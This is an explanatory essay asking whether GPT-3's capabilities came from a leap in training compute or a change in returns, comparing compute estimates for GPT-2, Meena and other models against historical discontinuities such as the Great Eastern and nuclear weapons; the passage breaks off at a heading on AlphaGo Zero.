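# GPT-3's scale: a jump in training investment or in the returns to it?

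## What GPT-3 was and how much larger it was than GPT-2

GPT-3 is a language model that the American company OpenAI described in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training. GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced fifteen months earlier, had 1.5 billion. Without further training, GPT-3 could attempt translation, quiz questions, arithmetic and many other tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and it did so far better than GPT-2. OpenAI had changed little in the method. It had mostly built a much larger model of the same kind and paid for the computation.

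### What a language model learns

A language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. Tokens are words or parts of words, and GPT-2's vocabulary held 50,257 of them. A word averaged about 1.4 tokens in the web text used for the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), expresses the probability of a whole passage as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

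During training, a program runs the model over passages of real text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. The error is measured by the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39, while giving every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would yield about 10.8. Researchers often report the exponential of the loss instead, called perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options that would produce the same loss. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that predates the modern internet, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 per word and GPT-3 had 20.5.

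Nothing in this procedure is specific to translation or arithmetic, but a model learns such skills because they help it predict text. In one web page from GPT-2's training data, a speaker complains about the word "perfume" and says it is somewhat better in French; the next word is "parfum". A model that has learned a little French will give that word a higher probability than one that has not. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would begin to perform the tasks that people demonstrate in ordinary writing, because doing so improves its predictions.

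In few-shot use of GPT-3, a person puts worked examples of a task in the prompt (the text that the model is to continue) and leaves the last one unfinished for the model to complete. The model's parameters don't change. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, Brown, Mann and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples. They called it one-shot use when the prompt had a single example and zero-shot use when it had only an instruction. Until then, the usual practice was fine-tuning, which means retraining the model for each new task on thousands of examples or more.

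On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-2 had answered only 4% of questions correctly without fine-tuning. GPT-3 answered 14.6% correctly with only an instruction and 29.9% with examples in the prompt. A smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task still did better, at 36.6%, but GPT-3 was approaching the performance of fine-tuned models on many tasks without being fine-tuned for any of them.

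### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. For models like GPT-2 and GPT-3 there is a simple rule:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

"Tokens" here means all the tokens that the model processes in training, so a text that the model goes through twice counts twice.

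The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter per token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. This takes about four operations per parameter because, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, each layer requires two calculations of roughly the same size as the forward one: one for the layer's own parameters and one for the error signal that goes back to the layer before it.

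OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. So:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Training compute is more conveniently measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a full day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Brown and colleagues use the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters and calculate that training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

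The rule is an approximation, but researchers still use it for dense models, in which every parameter helps process every token; *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) is a recent example. Brown and colleagues leave out attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, because it usually takes less than a tenth of the total compute. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, puts the true multiplier between 5 and 8 for most models and uses 6 as its baseline. Multipliers of 5 and 8 would put GPT-3's figure at 2.6 × 10²³ and 4.2 × 10²³. An error of that size would be much smaller than the one that affects GPT-2.

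### GPT-2's missing number

Radford and colleagues published GPT-2's parameter count and the size of its dataset, 40 gigabytes of text, but not the number of epochs, or full passes through the dataset, in the training run. Without that number, we can't calculate the token count used in the formula. Every figure for GPT-2's training compute is therefore an outside estimate, and the estimates differ a lot.

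*Inverse Scaling* (2023) assumes GPT-2 was trained on 28 billion tokens in all, based on a comparison with GPT-3's training data. Komatsuzaki (2019), in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, allowed for either 20 or 100 epochs, which he converted into 106 or 530 tokens per parameter. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, estimated about 42 epochs but called the numbers shaky. To convert his estimate into tokens, we can use Kaplan and colleagues' count of 22.9 billion tokens in 96 gigabytes of similar text, which suggests that GPT-2's 40 gigabytes hold roughly 9.5 billion. The formula then gives the following.

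| Basis of the estimate | Tokens processed | GPT-2's training compute (FLOP) | GPT-3's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inverse Scaling* | 28 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | about 1,250 |
| Komatsuzaki, 20 epochs | 160 billion | 1.4 × 10²¹ | about 220 |
| Thomas, 42 epochs | 400 billion | 3.6 × 10²¹ | about 88 |
| Komatsuzaki, 100 epochs | 800 billion | 7.2 × 10²¹ | about 44 |

The highest estimate is almost thirty times the lowest. A range this wide is not unusual when a model's developer has left out a key detail. *Estimation*, a guide to the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, allows a 90% interval of tenfold in either direction for an estimate that rests on ambiguous details.

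Some evidence favors the middle of the table. Brown and colleagues write that they scaled up the "length of training" relative to GPT-2. If they meant tokens, GPT-2 processed fewer than 300 billion of them, and GPT-3 used at least 117 times as much compute, since the parameter count alone accounts for a factor of 117. A year after GPT-2, Kaplan and colleagues at the same company ordinarily trained their test models, the largest of which was about the size of GPT-2, for 250,000 steps with GPT-2's batch size, or 131 billion tokens. A similar schedule for GPT-2 would have taken 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and GPT-3 would have used about 270 times as much.

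Hardware records for GPT-2 are too incomplete to provide a second estimate of the number of operations used in training. Synced (2019) reported 256 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips at a total of $256 an hour, but gave no duration. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who gives 168 hours on "32 TPU v3 chips" at $8 an hour each. That is also $256 an hour, so Karpathy's "chips" are probably units of eight cores. The operation count also depends on how much of the chips' peak speed the training run achieved, which is still unknown.

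GPT-3 probably took over a hundred times as much compute to train as GPT-2, as is commonly said. The best guess is a factor in the low hundreds, though nobody outside OpenAI can show this.

### The models in between

Language models larger than GPT-2 already existed when GPT-3 appeared. Brown and colleagues list a series of steadily growing models with their rounded sizes.

| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters | Multiple of the model above |
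|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI | 2018 | 100 million | |
| BERT | Google | 2018 | 300 million | 3 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 5 |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 2019 | 8 billion | 5.3 |
| T5 | Google | 2019 | 11 billion | 1.4 |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 2020 | 17 billion | 1.5 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion | 10 |

GPT-3 was over 100 times the size of GPT-2, but only about 10 times the size of Turing-NLG, the largest dense model until then, which Microsoft had announced three months before. (Sparse models are excluded because they use only some of their parameters for each token, so their parameter counts overstate the compute they need.) Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had together increased the size of the largest dense model 11-fold since GPT-2, so on a logarithmic scale, about half of the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 happened before GPT-3 came out.

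The jump was nearly the same size in training compute. T5 had fewer parameters than Turing-NLG, and only half of them were active for any one token, but Google trained it on a trillion tokens. Brown and colleagues put its training compute at 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, so GPT-3 used 9.5 times as much. GPT-3 was therefore a jump of two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) over OpenAI's earlier models, but only one over the largest models in the field. Whether even the smaller jump broke a trend depends on which trend it is compared with.

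### What OpenAI kept and what it changed

GPT-3 kept GPT-2's training objective, predicting the next token, and most of its architecture. Both models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each combine attention with simpler calculations on every token. GPT-3 also kept GPT-2's methods for setting the initial parameters and cutting text into tokens. GPT-2 had 48 layers, each 1,600 units wide, while GPT-3 had 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide. The number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of layers and to the square of the width, so doubling the depth and making each layer 7.7 times as wide multiplies it by about 118, which accounts for almost all of the difference in size.

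The only architectural change the paper singles out is to the attention in alternate layers of GPT-3, where each token draws only on nearby tokens instead of on everything before it. This saves compute on long texts, but according to *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), the saving is negligible in models above 100 billion parameters, where other calculations use almost all of the compute. The change is therefore unlikely to explain what GPT-3 could do.

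OpenAI also doubled the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, from 1,024 tokens to 2,048. This directly helps few-shot use, since the examples have to fit inside the window.

The data changed more. For GPT-2, OpenAI had collected about 8 million web pages linked from Reddit posts that had a minimum level of approval from other users, and had removed Wikipedia. For GPT-3, it used Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. OpenAI cut the archive's 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes by using a classifier to select pages that resembled better sources and by removing near-duplicates. Filtered Common Crawl supplied 60% of the training text, an enlarged version of GPT-2's dataset 22%, two collections of books 8% each, and Wikipedia 3%. OpenAI sampled the sources it considered better out of proportion to their size, so the training run went through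 Wikipedia 3.4 times but through less than half of the Common Crawl text.

The models also differed in length of training, for which the ratio of tokens to parameters matters more than the total number of tokens. GPT-3 processed 1.7 tokens per parameter, compared with somewhere between 19 and 530 for GPT-2, on the estimates above. OpenAI had used most of the additional compute to train a larger model and relatively little to train on more text, in line with the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted a few months earlier.

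Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 mixes the effect of size with the effect of different data. Brown and colleagues made a cleaner comparison possible by training eight models on the new data, each for 300 billion tokens, with sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The 1.3-billion-parameter model is close to GPT-2 in size. Training it took 2.38 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training the largest model took 132 times as much.

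Did GPT-3's new abilities come from an unusually large increase in spending, from a change in what a given amount of spending buys, or from both? If spending was the cause, could such an increase happen only once?

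## The difference between a jump in inputs and a jump in returns

A laboratory can get a much better model by paying for more of the same, or by finding a way to get more out of what it pays for. In symbols:

y = f(x, a)

The function f relates capability y, such as a test score, to the resources spent, x, and the technique, a, which covers the architecture, training data and training method. An input jump occurs when x rises far above its earlier trend, and a change in returns occurs when the same x produces much more y than it used to. Either can make y leap, so a leap alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

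### Three ways for a score to leap

Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a model's score, so that y = 10 × log₁₀(a × x), where y is the score, x is the compute, and a is a multiplier on compute that starts at 1. The best model uses 100 units of compute and scores 20. Developers normally double their compute every year, which adds about 3 points, so next year's best model should use 200 units and score 23, but it scores 40.

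Perhaps its developer spent 10,000 units instead of 200. The logarithm of 10,000 is 4, so the score is 40. The technique is the same and the curve is still smooth. Anyone who knew the curve and the budget could have calculated the score in advance.

Perhaps the developer spent the expected 200 units but had found a technique that makes each unit 50 times as effective. Then a is 50, a × x is 10,000, and the score is again 40. A forecaster who knew the budget but not the technique would have predicted a score of 23. Other developers can get the same gain at almost no extra cost once they learn the technique.

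Or perhaps the developer spent 200 units on the old technique, and f was never smooth. At some threshold between 100 and 200 units, models acquire an ability worth 17 extra points on the test. Katja Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, discusses a physical example, the nuclear pile, which goes quickly from essentially inert to extremely reactive as people add fissile material. The model will also score 40 if f is continuous but has a steep stretch where a doubling is worth 20 points instead of 3, and the model crosses it.

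A new technique and a threshold both count as changes in returns, but in this example the technique raises the scores of models of every size, while the threshold makes no difference to models below it. Above the threshold, the curve may go back to 3 points per doubling.

The classification also depends on whether x is measured in compute or dollars. If the price of chips halved, a laboratory with an unchanged budget could train with twice the compute. That would be a rise in inputs if x is compute, but a change in returns if x is dollars. Compute is the convenient choice for GPT-3 because Brown and colleagues published the amount used to train it, and Kaplan and colleagues had already fitted a scaling law for compute.

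### Why GPT-2 and GPT-3 are not enough

These examples are easy because the curve, the budget and the technique are given. The real case is harder because OpenAI changed the compute, the training data and the context window together between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Two models also give no information about the shape of f between them.

Suppose that compute rose from 100 units to 10,000 and the score rose from 20 to 40. A smooth curve that gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute would fit both results. So would a curve that gains only 5 points per tenfold increase, if the larger model also used a new technique that adds 10 points at every size. A curve that stays flat until somewhere above 1,000 units and then jumps 20 points would fit too. Two results are too few to distinguish between these explanations, so a perfect fit is not evidence for any of them.

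The way out is to train smaller models with the new technique as well. The explanations then predict different scores:

| Explanation | New technique, 100 units | New technique, 1,000 units | New technique, 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute on a smooth curve | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Half from compute, half from the new technique | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| More compute across a threshold | 20 | 20 | 40 |

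The largest model would score 40 under every explanation, so its score can't distinguish between them. The smallest model uses the same compute as the old model that scored 20, so any difference between their scores comes from the technique. The middle model's score shows whether performance rises smoothly with compute or jumps at a threshold.

Brown and colleagues' eight models are a series of this kind, covering a range of about 1,400-fold in compute. Comparing the 1.3-billion-parameter model with GPT-2 gives only a rough estimate of what the new data and longer context contributed, because GPT-2's compute is so uncertain. Models from other developers, such as Turing-NLG, are less helpful because they differ from GPT-3 in technique as well as size.

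Even in a series of models, a threshold between two neighboring sizes can go unnoticed. The widest gap in the GPT-3 series is at the top, between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

### Measuring a jump in years

How far above the trend does a result have to be before it counts as a jump? Grace's research group, AI Impacts, measures the distance in years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* amounts to this formula:

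discontinuity = (progress since the last record ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

In the example on that page, a technology had been improving by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units. Five years later, a new development took it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the formula subtracts the years that passed, a technology that makes no progress for a century and then gains a century's worth of progress at the old rate all at once has no discontinuity.

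For a quantity that grows by a steady percentage, the same formula works on logarithms. The researchers use their judgment to decide whether a trend is linear or exponential and when it began. They also need at least two earlier data points to establish a trend before they can measure a departure from it.

The model that scored 40 gained 20 points in a field that had been gaining 3 a year. That is 6.6 years of progress in one year, or a discontinuity of 5.6 years. The formula uses only y, so the result is the same whether the cause was a bigger budget, a new technique or a threshold.

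The formula works on x too. A developer who raised compute from 100 units to 10,000 went through 6.6 doublings in a year, so x is also 5.6 years ahead of schedule. If the leap came from the new technique or the threshold instead, x is exactly on schedule. The inputs explain the leap if they are as many years ahead as the results, but if the results are further ahead, returns have changed.

AI Impacts records any discontinuity of more than ten years and calls those of more than a hundred years large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only when a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend, since a point that misses a noisy or sparse trend is not very surprising. The ten-year threshold suits bridges and ships better than AI. If compute doubles every year, a model that appears one year after the last record needs about 2,000 times as much compute as that record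 to be ten years ahead of the trend. A jump can be startling for a field growing this fast and still fall far short of the threshold, so for GPT-3 the number of years is more useful than the label.

### A ship, a gun, a ceramic and a bomb

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends. Ten events produced a large and robust discontinuity in at least one trend. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so their results give at best an upper limit on how common such jumps are in technology generally. The individual cases are more useful here because some have a plausible cause.

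The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858, came to 22,990 tons by an old measure of cargo capacity. The largest fighting ships of the Royal Navy had grown from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 tons in 1855, or about 0.43% a year. At that rate, the sixfold increase to the size of the *Great Eastern* would take 419 years. Subtracting the three years that had passed since 1855 gives the 416-year discontinuity in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*.

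That number depends heavily on the choice of curve. The naval data also fit a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising and which would have reached infinite tonnage in about 1869. On that curve the ship was 11 years early, the most that any ship could have been in 1858. It held the record for length for 41 years.

AI Impacts attributes the *Great Eastern*'s leap in size to some combination of technological innovation and poor financial decisions, so it wasn't purely a jump in spending. The ship had a double iron hull and watertight compartments, and Nuño Sempere, in *Discontinuous Progress*, places it at the transition from wooden to metal ships. But iron can't account for most of the difference in size, because the *Persia*, the world's largest ship three years earlier, was also made of iron and was only slightly bigger than the largest warships. As far as Grace could tell in *Discontinuous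 progress in history* (2020), the *Great Eastern* was built because Brunel thought it would be good.

The ship was a commercial failure. Its owners never filled the holds and ran it at a loss for years before selling it. They expected the American voyage to bring in $700,000, but it brought in $120,000. Tonnage is closer to an input than to a result, because it measures how much ship someone paid for. GPT-3's parameter count is also closer to an input, since 175 billion parameters are a leap in size regardless of what the model can do.

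The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in 1918, may be a clearer case of people choosing to push a known technique. Its shells rose about 25 miles, which put the altitude record 227 years ahead of its trend. The gun was inaccurate, its payload was small and its barrel wore out quickly. Grace says she doesn't really know why it shot so much higher than earlier weapons, but suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time and wasn't worth building until Germany wanted to frighten a city. If so, the record jumped because the designers had a new goal and gave up other qualities for range.

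A jump can also come from a new technique, as happened with superconductors, which are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. From 1911 to 1986, physicists raised the highest such temperature by about 0.41 kelvin a year, and many thought the accepted theory ruled out anything above roughly 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found superconductivity in an unexpected class of ceramics. The following year one of these, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, raised the record from 35 to 93 kelvin, equal to about 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. More effort on the earlier materials doesn't explain this jump, because the researchers were working with a different kind of material.

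Progress after the two jumps also differed. AI Impacts found that after the new ceramic, superconductor temperatures rose by 5.7 kelvin per year, about fourteen times as fast as before, while nobody built a longer ship than the *Great Eastern* until 1899. This is what we would expect if a new technique leaves room for further improvement and a burst of spending brings forward growth that would have come later. But these are only two cases, and the ship's commercial failure may be enough to explain why nobody followed it.

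Nuclear weapons involved a jump in both inputs and returns. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half the power of TNT per kilogram to about twice. The first nuclear weapons had 4,500 times the power of TNT per kilogram. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the discontinuity at around seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. The Manhattan Project, which produced these weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

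Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, guesses that spending mostly didn't cause the jump in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons. Nuclear reactions release roughly a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material to start. Even a small program running for centuries would have gone suddenly from having no nuclear weapons to having very powerful ones. On this account, the spending mainly determined when the jump happened. Grace calls her guesses speculative, and a reader objected that the United States later built a nuclear weapon with a yield of only 10 tons of TNT. The reply was that the relevant measure is power per kilogram, by which the small weapon is much closer to other nuclear weapons.

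Explosive power per kilogram rose more than two-thousandfold with an early nuclear weapon, but explosive power per dollar may not have risen at all. In 2014 prices, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, while the nuclear weapon cost about $16,800 for the same explosive power, or $111,000 including development. AI Impacts sees no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, though it considers this evidence weak, partly because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of the bomb.

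### The argument over how to classify GPT-3

In a 2020 online discussion about technological discontinuities, participants disagreed over whether GPT-3 was one. One participant considered it an almost perfect example of continuous progress, because OpenAI had noticed that language models improve with scale according to a regular law, tested whether the law would continue to hold, and found that it did. The participant argued that when a developer gets better results by pushing further along a predicted scaling law, any discontinuity is in resource investment. In the participant's view, this is quite different from a technological discontinuity, because we can model investment and see that a sudden leap in it is unlikely.

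The reply was that what matters is how far GPT-3 lowered the best perplexity on large collections of internet text and how long the training took, not the law or the researchers' reasons for trusting it. Someone added that perplexity may not be the only measure that matters. AI Impacts' own investigation had counted several jumps that came from leaps in investment.

In the notation above, the claim that the scaling law held is about f, and a smooth f doesn't guarantee that y progressed continuously from one year to the next. The developer who went from 100 units to 10,000 followed the curve exactly and still arrived 5.6 years early. So the reply is right that a law's success can't show that progress was gradual. But it doesn't refute the other participant, who asked only that people distinguish the two causes and readily accepted that investment can produce jumps.

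The claim that leaps in investment are easy to rule out is the more doubtful part of the argument. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* offers some support for this claim. If more hardware were a cheap way to get outsized gains, developers would already be using a lot of it, so a sudden gain from hardware requires the opportunity to appear suddenly. That is a good reason to expect such leaps to be rare, but it is weaker when developers have only just learned how returns change with investment, because an opportunity can exist for years before anyone has good enough evidence to invest in it.

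A laboratory that secretly spends 1,000 times as much on a known method as anyone has before is a hard case for both sides. In the example field, the previous best model used 100 units of compute and scored 20. A year later the laboratory uses 100,000 units and scores 50, while its rivals use 200 and score 23. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, so the laboratory's compute and score are both nine years ahead of schedule.

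Judged only by its size and speed, the improvement is a nine-year discontinuity, which is what matters first to the rivals. It would look the same if the laboratory had spent 200 units and found a technique that makes each unit as effective as 500, but the two cases lead to very different expectations. If the improvement came from a technique, a single leaked document could let the rivals score 50 on their existing budgets, and the laboratory could gain another 30 points by raising its spending 1,000-fold, to 200,000 units. If it came from spending, the rivals already know the method but still need 100,000 units to match the result, and the laboratory would have to spend 100 million to gain another 30 points.

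Classifying the leap by its cause gets all of this right, but it doesn't help outsiders predict the leap. If they extrapolate from public budgets, they will predict a score of 23, and they will be equally wrong whether the laboratory has hidden a larger budget or an invention. They might notice purchases of chips or electricity. They might also hear the result of a trial run at a hundredth of the final size, which the laboratory has good reason to try first because it adds only 1% to the cost. Their ability to predict the leap depends on how well they can observe x, and knowing that f is smooth won't make up for a budget they can't see. It therefore makes sense to measure the leap by its results and then work out how much of it the inputs explain.

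OpenAI published GPT-3's compute, but participants in the 2020 discussion still disagreed about whether investment had jumped. The participant who wanted to separate a jump in investment from a jump in returns doubted that there had been a leap in investment, and thought that if language models had seen one, it had come in 2018 or 2019. Another replied that OpenAI had spent more money than other groups and built a much larger model sooner than expected. The first participant's impression was that GPT-3 had followed existing trends pretty well, but they hadn't looked into it deeply.

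## Was GPT-3 above the trend in training compute?

GPT-3's training compute was about a year ahead of the trend set by OpenAI's earlier language models, but in line with the trend for the largest training runs across AI. Each side of the 2020 discussion could therefore have pointed to a trend that supported its view.

AI Impacts' formula puts these comparisons in the same unit, months ahead of the trend. For example, GPT-3 used 163 times as much compute as GPT-2. At tenfold growth a year, that increase would take 26.6 months. OpenAI took 15.4 months, so GPT-3 was 11 months early. The compute figures in the table below come from Epoch AI's current list of notable models, which gives 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3.

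| Comparison | Starting point | GPT-3 as a multiple | Trend per year | Months needed on trend | Months taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Turing-NLG, February 2020 | 10.3 | 20-fold | 9.3 | 3.5 | 6 months early |
| Compute, OpenAI's GPT models | GPT-2, February 2019 | 163 | 10-fold | 26.6 | 15.4 | 11 months early |
| Compute, all language models | Meena (Google), January 2020 | 2.8 | 10-fold | 5.4 | 4.0 | 1 month early |
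| Compute, all AI | AlphaStar (DeepMind), October 2019 | 2.8 | 6.9-fold | 6.4 | 6.9 | on schedule |

The tenfold and 6.9-fold rates come from trends that Epoch AI fitted in 2024. The tenfold rate covers the ten largest language models at any time between June 2017 and May 2024, and the 6.9-fold rate covers the ten largest AI models of any kind between 2010 and June 2020.

Being a month or two ahead of or behind the trend means little, because even the compute estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be too high or too low by a factor of three. When compute grows tenfold a year, a factor of three equals almost six months of growth.

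### Parameters

Parameters are the easiest input to compare, because developers usually publish the count. OpenAI's GPT-1 had about 100 million in June 2018, and Turing-NLG had 17 billion in February 2020, so the largest models had grown about 20-fold a year. At that rate, the largest dense model would have had about 41 billion parameters at the end of May 2020 and reached GPT-3's 175 billion in late November.

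The answer changes somewhat with the starting point. If the trend begins with GPT-2 instead of GPT-1, growth was only 11-fold a year, the forecast for May 2020 is 34 billion parameters, and GPT-3 was eight months early. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, fitted trends to 238 notable AI systems of all kinds. Parameter counts grew about 26% a year (0.1 orders of magnitude) until 2018, then about eightfold a year (0.9 orders of magnitude) until 2022. GPT-3 was almost ten years early at the earlier rate and ten months early at the later one. The earlier rate is a poor basis for comparison because growth had sped up two years before GPT-3. The later rate is also flawed, because it was fitted to data that include GPT-3 and its successors, which nobody could have used for a forecast in early 2020.

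A tenfold step over the previous record was unusual. Villalobos and colleagues found only about four steps of that size in the history of language models. The others were Hiero, IBM's Watson and Word2Vec. Word2Vec is the only one of those three since 2010, and it is hardly comparable to GPT-3 because it is a method for representing single words as lists of numbers.

The step may have been so large for an engineering reason. The same researchers noticed that developers had published many language models below 20 billion parameters and a good number above 70 billion, but very few in between. A single computing node, usually 8 or 16 graphics chips with fast connections, could train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Training a larger one meant splitting it across several nodes, which took a lot of new code and expertise. Having done that work, a developer had little reason to stop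 at 40 billion. If this is right, a 41-billion-parameter model was never very likely to come between Turing-NLG and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Villalobos and colleagues are confident that the threshold exists but unsure that it is a big enough obstacle to explain the gap. The practitioners they wrote to did not describe it as a major factor in training decisions. They also suggest that GPT-3 produced the gap, since developers who wanted to beat it mostly built models at least as large. That would explain why few mid-sized models followed GPT-3, but not why OpenAI skipped that range.

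GPT-3 also looks more exceptional by parameter count than by compute, because OpenAI had put most of its additional compute into size.

### OpenAI's own models

GPT-3 looks furthest ahead of the trend when compared with GPT-2, but that comparison also uses the least certain numbers. Epoch AI estimates GPT-2's training compute at 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, near the middle of the other outside estimates. GPT-3 would be 22 months early using the lowest of those estimates and four months early using the highest.

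The tenfold trend is also a weak baseline because it averages over a period that runs to 2024, and training compute for the largest language models grew faster before GPT-3 than after it. Against a faster trend, GPT-3 would be less far ahead of schedule.

OpenAI's own training compute had grown even faster before GPT-3. GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and GPT-2, eight and a half months later, took 106 times as much. The increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was somewhat larger but took almost twice as long. At the earlier pace, a model released in May 2020 would have taken about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 30 times as much as GPT-3. Two models are not enough to establish a trend, and GPT-1 was a small project even for its time. Still, these numbers fit the suggestion in the 2020 discussion that any leap in investment came in 2018 or 2019.

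OpenAI also trained systems other than language models. In December 2019 it published a paper on OpenAI Five, which plays the computer game Dota 2 and took 6.7 × 10²² FLOP to train, 35 times as much as GPT-2. An earlier Dota program from August 2017 had taken 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so OpenAI's largest training runs had been growing about 7.5-fold a year. GPT-3 was less than four months ahead of this trend.

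On a logarithmic scale, OpenAI had already gone about 70% of the way from GPT-2's training compute to GPT-3's with a game-playing system. A good part of the apparent leap in the GPT series came from OpenAI's decision to train a language model with compute on a scale it had already used for a different project.

### All language models

Before GPT-3, Google had already trained a model with much more compute than T5, the largest earlier training run in Brown and colleagues' comparison. That model was Meena, a chatbot published in January 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3, published four months later, used 2.8 times as much.

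GPT-3's training compute was close to the trend at any reasonable growth rate. If the trend was tenfold growth a year, GPT-3 came about six weeks early. Growth was faster in the year before GPT-3. The compute used in the largest language model training run rose 58-fold in less than twelve months, from GPT-2 to Meena. On that trend, GPT-3 came about a month late.

Meena is easy to overlook because it set no record for size. No dense model before GPT-3 had more than 17 billion parameters, so by the usual formula Google must have trained Meena on at least a trillion tokens, more than three times as many as GPT-3 processed. Google used its compute to train for longer rather than to build a larger model, as OpenAI did.

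This comparison depends on a single estimate, Epoch AI's figure for Meena's training compute. If the true figure were a third of that, Meena would be about level with T5, and GPT-3 would be seven months early.

### "AI and Compute" and the slowdown after it

GPT-3 fell far below the trend that OpenAI had published for AI as a whole. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", collected estimates for prominent systems that had used a lot of compute for their time. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. Compute rose 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings, in the 61 months between AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind trained to play Go in 2017.

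OpenAI estimated training compute by counting the operations when a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the training time, and assumed that the chips achieved about a third of that speed. The two methods agreed closely for AlexNet, at 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, and OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. It attributed the growth in compute partly to better chips but mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

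A 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet puts AlphaGo Zero's training compute at about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the compute used in the largest training runs had kept doubling every 3.4 months for the next 31 months, it would have reached about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP by May 2020, almost 300 times what GPT-3 used. On that trend, the largest training run would have matched GPT-3's compute more than two years earlier.

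In 2021 Lyzhov argued in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI announced it. He added recent large experiments to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used by the largest experiments had grown by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten doublings in the three years before. GPT-3 was the largest of the new experiments, and by his figures it used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. He estimated that an experiment would need roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute to return to the trend. Extending the trend directly from AlphaGo Zero to the spring of 2021 gives an even larger shortfall, of more than a thousandfold.

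The discussion below his post shows how much such comparisons depend on uncertain estimates. Lyzhov calculated that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft II, had taken 2 × 10²³ FLOP. A reader pointed to an earlier calculation of 2.4 × 10²⁴, which would have meant that the trend had roughly continued. That calculation assumed DeepMind had trained 600 agents in parallel for 14 days. Lyzhov replied that there were 12 types of agent and that the 600 were successive versions, many of which were no longer learning. Another reader thought Lyzhov had confused chips with boards of several chips and that the right answer was 6 × 10²². Epoch AI now gives 1.1 × 10²³. The highest estimate is 40 times the lowest, even though all are for one system that DeepMind had described publicly.

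### How much compute AlphaGo Zero used

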